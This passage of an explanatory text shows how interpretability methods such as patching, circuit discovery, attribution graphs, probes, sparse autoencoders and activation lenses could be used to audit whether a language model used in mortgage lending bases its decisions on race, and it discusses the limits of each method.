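A language model has far more places to patch than the toy network. Researchers usually begin with the residual stream, replacing its numbers for one token after one layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes such an experiment on models including OLMo-2-13B, which is about the size of the mortgage model. The source prompt says that a linguist will see a student, then asks who will see the student. The destination prompt replaces the linguist with an actor. Patching is effective at the word for the person in early layers and at the final token in late layers. An auditor who patched only the county's tokens in a late layer could therefore find no effect, because the information had already moved to the end of the application.

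Patching a whole activation changes everything that later parts of the network calculate from it. Path patching lets the change reach only selected parts. In the toy network, debts affect the score through both h1 and h2. If the refused applicant's debts fall from 20,000 to 10,000 and only h1 receives the new figure, the score rises from 0 to 2. If only h2 receives it, the score rises to 1. If both do, it rises to 3. Two-thirds of the effect therefore passes through h1, which compares income with debts, and a third through h2, which also contains the district.

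Wang and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that carries out a particular behaviour. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average gap of 3.56 between the two scores.

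The researchers worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct path from each head to the scores with values from sentences containing three unrelated names. They found three heads that strongly favoured the right name. These "name mover" heads copy the name they attend to, and they attend mostly to Mary. Path patching then showed that four earlier heads reduce their attention to John. Those four heads depend in turn on heads that detect the repetition of "John". The circuit has 26 heads. In effect, it finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other.

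To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. The remaining heads kept 87% of the gap. The researchers call this faithfulness, but it does not guarantee that the circuit is complete, since a smaller circuit without two of the seven groups of heads came even closer to the full model. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. For most sets of heads they did, but a search for the worst case found a set whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original gap. Other parts of the model evidently contributed to the output in ways that the 26 heads did not account for. The study also left the feedforward layers in place, and the model could not do the task when all of them except the first were removed.

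The circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model rules out a name because it appears twice, a second mention of Mary should make the model more likely to choose the wrong name. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An additional mention of John had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The task remains a common test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because a one-token answer is easy to score. A mortgage decision of A or B is also easy to score, but the considerations behind it are much less clear-cut than whether a name is repeated.

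### When other parts compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, the gap between the model's scores for the two names fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads that don't normally copy the name to the output had started doing so. The researchers called these backup heads and suspected that they came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to cope without them.

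McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with every other part held at its original value. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced and the outputs of later layers can change as a result. For the middle layers, these later changes restored about 70% of the loss, so replacing a layer that had added 1 point to the score would lower it by only about 0.3. Part of the recovery came from later attention layers adding more to the score. The rest came from feedforward layers that normally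 lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less.

Self-repair also varies from case to case. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of single attention heads on ordinary text. For some heads, the model repaired almost none of the loss on one word and more than all of it on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the model computes its scores. Suppose one head adds 0.5 to an answer's score, the other parts add 4, and the divisor is 1, giving a score of 4.5. If setting the head to zero also shrinks the divisor to 0.85, the score rises to 4 ÷ 0.85, or about 4.7, even though the head supported the answer. Rushing and Nanda observed this effect in a real model.

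Self-repair therefore weakens an operator's defence in a dispute if it relies on removing a head and getting the same decision. Suppose an expert removes a head that passes on the applicant's county, and the model still refuses the loan. That head may have caused the original refusal, with other heads taking over once it was removed.

A backup head resembles someone who would have set fire to the house an hour later if nobody else had. This differs from the case of the two merged fires, both of which were burning. A strict but-for test clears the person who did burn the house down, because it would have burned anyway, but most people would still hold that person responsible. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether the responsible part of a network is the one that produced the effect in the intact model or the ones that compensate after its removal. They suggest that the computer scientist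 Joseph Halpern's work on "actual causality" may help. Roughly, Halpern allows an investigator to hold some other facts at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. The second person never lit a fire, and if that fact is held fixed, the house survives without the first person's fire. In a network, an investigator can likewise freeze the backup heads at their original values and then remove the main head to measure its direct effect.

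Freezing parts of the network can create a combination of activations that the network would never produce by itself. An expert should therefore report the direct effect alongside the total effect, and test likely backup parts together with the main one. Rerunning the model on a changed application avoids the problem, because every head then processes the new text normally.

### Finding circuits automatically

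Wang and colleagues had to inspect many heads by hand. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and flagged those with unusually large effects on the score gap, they found only one of the three name movers. Testing each place separately also takes many runs, because a 1,000-token application has 48,000 places to patch in the residual stream of a 48-layer model. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects from gradients instead of measuring each one.

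*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a simple loop that many programs use to find circuits. The program starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time. If the output stays within a set tolerance, the program leaves that part out. Otherwise, it puts the part back. For the toy bank's refused applicant, a program that replaces each removed part's value with zero discards h3 and keeps h1 and h2.

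The loop can stop too early. If one part adds 5 to the score and another subtracts 5, removing either changes the output, so the program keeps both, even though removing them together would leave the score unchanged. Several different circuits may also reproduce the same output, which makes it harder for independent analysts to agree.

A circuit that fits one applicant may also fail for someone almost identical. For a person in district 1 who earns 19,900 and owes 20,000, h1 is zero, so the program discards it. If that person earned 21,000, h1 would be 0.1 and add 0.2 to the score, but the circuit would leave this out. Hadad and colleagues address this with verification software, which can prove that a circuit stays within the tolerance for every input in a stated range, instead of checking a sample.

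They tested the approach on four small image-recognition tasks, building 100 circuits for each. The table gives the share of circuits that matched the full network throughout a small range around the original images.

| Task | Ordinary method | Method with proof | Average time per circuit with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
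| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The ordinary method took less than a second and produced only slightly smaller circuits. When Hadad and colleagues varied the values that replaced the discarded parts, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages still matched the full network, depending on the task, compared with all of those found with proof.

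Verification software cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, so a bank could not obtain such a proof for its mortgage model. The software may be able to handle a small network that scores tables of figures. If so, a bank using one could show that the same internal parts account for the decisions on all applicants in a stated range of incomes and debts.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, introduced a way to map a model's calculation in terms of concepts instead of heads and layers. Hidden units usually respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so the researchers replaced the feedforward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. They trained it to reproduce the output of those layers using features, which are directions that people can try to label. They then used the resulting model to draw an attribution graph for one prompt at a time.

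In such a graph, the nodes are the input tokens, the features active on that prompt and the possible output tokens. Each arrow has a number showing how much one node directly contributed to another. These graphs link a model's internal features, whereas the token graphs mentioned earlier link words in its written reasoning. For a refused mortgage, a graph might connect the name of the county to a feature that analysts have labelled "deprived area", and that feature to the answer B. The graph for the next applicant could look quite different.

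The substitute does not reproduce the original layers exactly, so the graph also includes error nodes for the difference. If a feedforward layer lowered the score for approval by 2 and the features account for only 1.7 of that, an error node represents the remaining 0.3. Error nodes make the totals match, but nobody can say what they stand for, so the graph only partly explains a refusal that depends heavily on them.

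Attention causes a larger gap, because the method fixes each head's attention proportions at their values on the prompt so that the contributions add up simply. The graph can then trace what a head carried from the county to the final token, but not why the head attended to the county instead of the income. The decisive step in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found was of this kind, since earlier heads steered the name movers' attention away from John. A graph with fixed attention would show that the name movers copied "Mary", but not why they copied that name instead of "John".

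Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the detailed examples they published come from those successes. An operator therefore can't count on getting a useful graph for a particular disputed refusal. If the operator does produce one, the other side should ask how many similar cases it tried and left out.

Later work has made the method easier to use. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* announced free tools and invited outsiders to study graphs that its own researchers had not yet analysed. Software can draw the graphs, but people still have to interpret them. Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Anthropic's involvement makes these weaker evidence than an independent test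 would be. One outside project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, tries to automate the labelling. Its evidence covers short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B, a model about a sixth the size of the one in the mortgage experiment, and the project does not yet model where attention goes.

A graph describes the substitute model, so what it shows needs to be tested on the original. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for drawing the graphs, lets users set a feature to any value and observe how the model's output changes. If a graph shows the "deprived area" feature as a cause of the output, the bank can set that feature to the value it has for an application with a different county and see whether the output changes from B to A. The same doubts about replacement values and self-repair apply to this test as to any other patch.

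## Probing hidden layers for what the network represents

An analyst who patches a feature labelled "deprived area" learns nothing about deprivation if the feature actually responds to long addresses. Probing starts with a concept, such as the applicant's district, rather than a feature. The analyst then trains a small classifier to predict that concept from the activations.

### Building a linear probe

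Most probes are linear, which means that they take a weighted sum of the activations. Building one takes five steps:

1. Run the network on a large set of applications and save the activations from one layer.
2. Label each application with the property, for example 1 for district 1 and 0 for district 0.
3. Fit the formula p = σ(w·h + b). Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a bias, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the network as it was.
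4. Test the probe on applications it has not seen.
5. Repeat at other layers to find where the property becomes easy to read.

Suppose that half of the toy bank's applicants live in each district, and that debts of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 are equally common in both. The unit h3 copies the district, so a probe on h3 with a weight of 10 and a bias of −5 gives a probability of 99.3% for everyone in district 1 and 0.7% for everyone else. It is right every time. On h2, the best fit has a weight of 1.39 and a bias of −2.08:

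| Value of h2 | Applicants who produce it | Actual share in district 1 | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | District 0, debts of 10,000 | 0% | 11% |
| 1 | District 0, debts of 20,000; district 1, debts of 10,000 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | District 0, debts of 30,000; district 1, debts of 20,000 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | District 1, debts of 30,000 | 100% | 89% |

This probe predicts the correct district for two-thirds of applicants, compared with half for guessing. Ranking the units by probe accuracy would put h3 above h2, even though only h2 carries the district into the decision, because probe accuracy measures whether the information is available in a unit, not whether the network uses it.

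A probe can also find information in a hidden layer that was already readable in the input. If an application gives a county, and the county is a fair guide to ethnicity, then ethnicity can be predicted to that extent before the network processes the application. A probe result is therefore more informative when the analyst also trains a simple classifier on the text of the applications and reports how well it performs.

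### Checking what the probe learned by itself

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that activations almost certainly identify the whole text, which suggests that the activations of modern language models do preserve everything in the input.

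Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They were probing ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar connects the words to these tags, so a probe has to memorise them one by one. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

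A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was barely more accurate on real parts of speech but much better at memorising random tags. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

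The control can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe that memorises. An auditor probing for ethnicity could run a similar check by giving each first name in the applications a random label. If a probe learns these labels nearly as well as the real ones, it may have memorised a list of names.

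*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to this reasoning, questioning the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags and about 94% on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests pointed the opposite way. The objection is reasonable because the activations do indicate which word is present, and each word determines its random tag. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt that the network represents the property, but it does not prove that the property is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still presents the control task as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

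Controls are most useful when they test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The study scored each probe by how often it ranked a success above a failure, where guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

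A lender's auditor could likewise shuffle the ethnicity labels among applicants from the same county. A probe that predicts ethnicity only from county information would do no better than one trained on the shuffled labels.

For a property that is a number, such as age, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares errors instead:

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task ÷ error on the control task).

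If a probe's estimates of applicants' ages are off by 4 years on average, and by 12 years when the probe is trained on shuffled ages, the reduction in error is 0.67.

### Removing the information and watching the output

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting that information and checking whether the model could still perform its task. They trained a linear probe for a property and set the activations to zero along the direction the probe relied on. Then they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label.

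They applied this to the final layer of BERT, a model that predicts words. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly when the words were visible in the input. Any damage to the activations may hurt performance, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
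|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Detailed parts of speech did matter, since removing them hurt prediction far more than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because BERT's activations have only 768 numbers and removing 738 directions of any kind leaves very little. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing the property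 hurt prediction (a rank correlation of 0.09), although six cases are too few to rule out a relation.

The answer also depended on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in most of its training, its accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. An operator who tests whether a loan model uses a property therefore has to run the test on loan decisions, with the prompt the model receives in use.

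On the toy network, the first probe would find the district in h3. Removing h3 changes nobody's score, which seems to show that the district doesn't affect the scores. Only the second probe would find the weaker trace of the district in h2, and removing that trace also removes the information about debts.

Elazar and colleagues checked for this kind of collateral loss by giving the model the deleted property as a separate input and retraining its last step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in the second case the procedure had evidently removed other information as well. The toy network would also fail this check, because restoring the district would leave the information about debts missing.

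A null result does not prove that the network ignores the property, because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find. In a deep network, later layers may still extract the property in a more complicated way or obtain it again from earlier tokens.

### Error rates and new kinds of applicant

A probe's accuracy on held-back cases indicates how well it works on cases similar to those it was trained on. If the same first names appear in the training and test sets, the test partly measures memorization, so a fair test reserves some names for the test set. A harder test uses applications from another year or branch, or free-text letters if the probe was trained on forms. An operator who wants to apply a probe to one disputed refusal needs test results for the same type of application.

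A single accuracy figure can also make a probe look better than it is. BERT's named-entity probe scored 93.5%, but always giving the most common answer scores 86.1%. Rare properties cause a related problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have taken parental leave, and a probe is right 90% of the time both for them and for everyone else. It flags 45 of the 50, but it also flags 95 of the other 950, so only about a third of the people it flags took the leave. An expert should therefore report false positives and false negatives separately, with the number of people in each group.

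The probabilities also need checking. A probe is calibrated if about 67% of the cases to which it gives 67% have the property. The probe on h2 gives 67% to everyone with a value of 2, including the refused applicant, but only half of those people live in district 1. The S-shaped curve of σ cannot match the actual shares of 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. To correct this, the analyst can group held-back cases by the probe's output and report the share observed in each group.

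### Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels, and people try to name them afterwards. It is a second network, usually with many more units than the activations it reads. Each unit i, called a feature, has a strength

f_i = ReLU(w_i·h + b_i),

and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction d_i per feature, in proportion to its strength, plus a constant c:

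h ≈ f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + c.

Training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty that limits how many features are active at once. The penalty is typically proportional to the total strength of the features. On the earlier network that represented five concepts with two numbers, an ideal sparse autoencoder would recover all five directions of the pentagon.

The directions come without names, so a person or a language model labels each one by reading the texts on which it is strongest and proposing what they have in common. The label may describe those texts well but weaker cases badly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) lists unpredictable gaps in coverage among the method's drawbacks.

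One cause of such gaps is feature absorption, which results from the penalty. Suppose the activations represent "in debt" and "has a payday loan" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1. Everyone with a payday loan is in debt, so their activations contain both. Two separate features can rebuild this with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds it just as well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is lower for the single feature, so training produces a payday-loan feature that also represents debt, and a feature labelled "in debt" that does not activate for these applicants. An auditor who relied on the label would conclude that the model had not represented their debts.

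Lan and colleagues recommend checking a feature's recall, the share of true cases on which it fires, and intervening to rule out absorption as the cause of the failures. Measuring recall requires labelled examples, which the method had seemed to make unnecessary.

Two studies in 2025 tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes built on the autoencoders' features with probes built directly on activations, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They expected features to help when examples were scarce, when one answer was rare, when some labels were wrong, or when the test cases differed from the training cases. Probes built on features did better on some datasets, but a toolkit that included them did not consistently outperform one with only ordinary methods.

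Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*). Plain linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of request. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes combining about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse on new ones, and retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A plain probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

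These results concern concepts that the researchers could name and label, which strongly favours plain probes. They are weaker evidence about searching for concepts nobody has thought of. A contribution from Anthropic's fellows programme in *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary research notes from the company, still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. For an operator who already knows which property is in dispute, a plain probe is cheaper and, on this evidence, at least as accurate.

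### Turning activations into words

Several newer methods translate activations into words. The oldest of these, the logit lens, converts the residual stream partway through the model into token scores, as if it came from the last layer. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activations. This works acceptably in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the model represents things differently.

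Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July, correct for the difference with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream would change the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get one table of numbers, J. To read an activation h, they compute

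word scores = output weights × normalised (J × h).

The words at the top of the list are those that such an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to produce, now or later. The toy network has only one step after its hidden layer, so its equivalent is the list of outgoing weights: 2, −1 and 0. A lens built from effects on the output misses h3 because its outgoing weight is 0, although a probe reads h3 perfectly.

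Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the answer depended on this representation, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the "spider" and "ant" directions were present, then swapped the two amounts without changing the rest of the activation. The model then answered 6. On 50 factual questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

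They also compared the lens with a kind of probe built by averaging the activations from prompts that imply the same unspoken concept. They split the probe's direction into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they also held the lens part at its original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer only 6% of the time. For questions like these, most of what the probe captured had little effect on the answer.

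A word on the list may still play no part in the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages and set it several tasks on each. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was readable whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. The same swap had almost no effect when the model had to continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares a reading that hasn't been tested this way to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

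Readings can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. Yet numbers appeared in the readings only when a question called for the count. A lender therefore cannot show that ethnicity played no part in a decision by pointing out that no word for it appeared in the readings.

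The lens may miss much of a loan decision when the model answers with a single letter. Anthropic reports that removing the strongest lens directions throughout a text reduced multi-step reasoning almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Choosing between A and B may be more like those last two tasks than like the spider question.

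Another limit is that the lens outputs only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "debt", "county" and "refuse" does not show how the words are connected. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic tested the method on its own models but has released code for others to use. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

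Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, produce whole sentences. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One receives an activation and writes a short description, and the other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers report as

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean).

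The reported scores reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. The descriptions can include traits of the user that the text only implies, such as gender or occupation. Someone investigating discrimination would look for this kind of information.

The descriptions can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some that named a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Training rewards descriptions that help the second model rebuild the activation, and doesn't require them to be true. The researchers advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. For a refused loan, "financial difficulty" might be a fair reading while "missed two payments in March" was invented. Including the invented detail in a refusal letter would be a false statement about the applicant.

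Some claims can be checked against the application itself. To test claims about what the model was computing, the researchers changed its activations. In one case, descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This shows that the description had some connection with the output, but a court would want to know why the edit failed in the other cases.

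### What the operator has to supply

An ordinary probe needs a concept that someone has named in advance and defined well enough to label. "Lives in district 1" is easy to label, but two people labelling the same applications for "seems unreliable" would disagree, and the probe would learn a mixture of their opinions. Sharkey and colleagues list the need for carefully chosen data and well-defined concepts among the method's open problems. Researchers can use lenses and autoencoders to find possible concepts that nobody had in mind, but they still need labelled cases to confirm them.

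Labels are hardest to get for protected characteristics such as ethnicity, and names or postcodes are imperfect substitutes. A probe trained on names learns how the network represents names, and it will probably misclassify people whose names suggest a background they don't have.

The analyst also needs the activations, and the Jacobian lens or a natural language autoencoder requires the weights as well. A bank that runs an open model on its own machines has both. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually has neither. The provider has the activations but not the applicants' records. To build a probe for a disputed refusal, either the provider would have to hand over its model's internal values or the bank would have to hand over its customers' personal data, and each has reason to protect what it holds.

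## Testing whether race or sex affected a decision

Suppose the applicant refused by the toy bank belongs to an ethnic minority and suspects that this is why. An analyst might train a probe that reads ethnicity from the network's activations, and the applicant's lawyer might want to show the result to a court. But as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points out in a proposal for a hiring audit tool, a model can detect demographic information without that information affecting its recommendation. The lawyer therefore needs evidence beyond the probe, and the evidence required depends on the kind of discrimination the applicant alleges.

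### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and for race the law allows few exceptions. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. American law similarly separates disparate treatment from disparate impact, but disparate treatment normally requires a discriminatory motive, which is awkward to apply to a network. The proposed amendment to Regulation B mentioned earlier targets disparate-impact claims.

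The toy network never receives applicants' ethnicity. Suppose that 80% of minority applicants live in district 1, compared with 20% of other applicants. Among people who earn 30,000 and owe 20,000, the network approves everyone in district 0 and refuses everyone in district 1. It therefore approves 20% of the minority applicants in this group and 80% of the others. Two applications that differed only in ethnicity would still get the same result. To detect the unequal effect, someone would need to know the applicants' ethnicity, which they can't learn by studying h2.

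A rule about places can also be direct discrimination. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered an electricity company that mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, and at a normal height elsewhere. The Court said that this could be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons connected with ethnicity. A network has no reasons in the ordinary sense, but its output might depend on ethnicity inferred from an address, or on the address alone. Evidence from inside the network could help to distinguish these cases, though how much weight a court would give to the difference is unsettled.

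| Evidence | Unequal treatment of a person | Unequal effects of a neutral rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with a name from another group | Strong, for the conditions tested | None |
| Real approval rates by group | Weak alone, because the groups may differ in income or debts | Essential |
| Probe that reads ethnicity | Shows that the information was available | None alone |
| Patching or steering an ethnicity direction | Shows that the information can change decisions | Little, though it may help to explain a gap |
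| Rerun with a different district | Shows that the district mattered, but not why | Helps to identify the rule responsible |

### Matched applications with different names

Economists have long tested employers by sending them identical résumés under different names. Tripathy and Buckmann adapted this method to mortgage applications, using 1,500 pairs that were identical except for the applicant's name. Each pair had one name from a list of 15 associated with White people and one from a list of 15 associated with Black people.

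Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names (409 of 1,500) and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names (407 of 1,500). The name changed the decision in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, 12 in favour of the White-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated one. Chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.83). The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of half a percentage point for Black-associated names to one of three-quarters of a point for White-associated names.

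In twelve pairs, the model refused someone whom it would have approved under the other name. The name was a but-for cause of those refusals, and the ten opposite cases don't change that. A regulator who compares overall approval rates would miss this and pass the model.

This still doesn't prove that race was the cause, because swapping two White-associated names might also change some borderline decisions. An expert could rerun the disputed application under 50 names from each group. If the model approved it under 45 of the White-associated names and five of the Black-associated ones, race would be a good explanation. If it approved 25 in each group, its decisions would vary haphazardly with the name, which is a fault in a lending model but poor evidence of racial discrimination.

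The scores behind the decision can matter too. Under American employment law, a claimant can succeed, with limited remedies, by showing that race was a motivating factor, even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. A name might lower the score for approval without changing the final answer from A to B. Tripathy and Buckmann also compared the gap between the two scores and found no significant difference between the groups.

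### What steering can prove

For each pair of names, the researchers subtracted the final-token activations for the White-associated name from those for the Black-associated name, then averaged the results to get one direction for each layer. The length of this average difference grew from near zero to about 1,200 at the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 at the last. But the activations themselves are large, and at the two layers where the researchers compared sizes, the average difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations.

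They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations during a run:

new activation = old activation + α × average difference.

They used values of α from 5 to 40, and subtracted the difference to push the other way. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. Pushing the 32 approved applications with White-associated names towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of them into refusals when α was 40. Pushing had much less effect on the other three combinations of name and original decision. In particular, pushing refused applications with Black-associated names towards the White average rarely produced approvals.

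The experiment is good evidence that this direction can change a mortgage decision, but poor evidence that the direction changed any particular decision. Changing a name moves the activations by the difference itself, on average, while the smallest push in the experiment was five times that. At 40 times, the push is roughly 40% of the size of the activations. Pushes this large could change a decision even if changing the name would not. The original matched pairs had already tested the effect of changing the name, and approval rates barely moved.

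Tripathy and Buckmann also ran a placebo test, using differences between names from the same racial group. These pushes changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the racial association of a name matters, not just any change of name. However, the placebo differences were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. They do not mention lengthening the placebo differences to match, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the weaker push.

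The differences were largest in late layers, but steering there had little effect. In another experiment, the researchers added the layer 46 difference at layer 24 instead, and all 32 approvals became refusals with α at only 10. They conclude that the model keeps a racial signal that could affect the decision and learns to suppress its influence. This is plausible, but the same doubt applies here, because the layer 46 difference is much longer than the one that normally occurs at layer 24.

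An expert also cannot assume that a result for one model holds for another. Qwen2.5-14B also had equal approval rates and a growing internal difference, but steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names and at later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering disrupted the model so badly that A and B together had less than half of the probability.

Sparse autoencoders did not help to locate the cause. Tripathy and Buckmann applied ready-made ones to four layers of Gemma and looked for features whose strength differed between the two groups of names, after allowing for credit score, income and the other financial details. The features that differed most had no recognisable connection with race. The information may be spread over many features, or autoencoders with about 16,000 features may be too small to isolate it. A lender that searches a list of labelled features for "ethnicity"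 and finds nothing therefore learns very little about whether race affected a decision.

### Swapping only the race information

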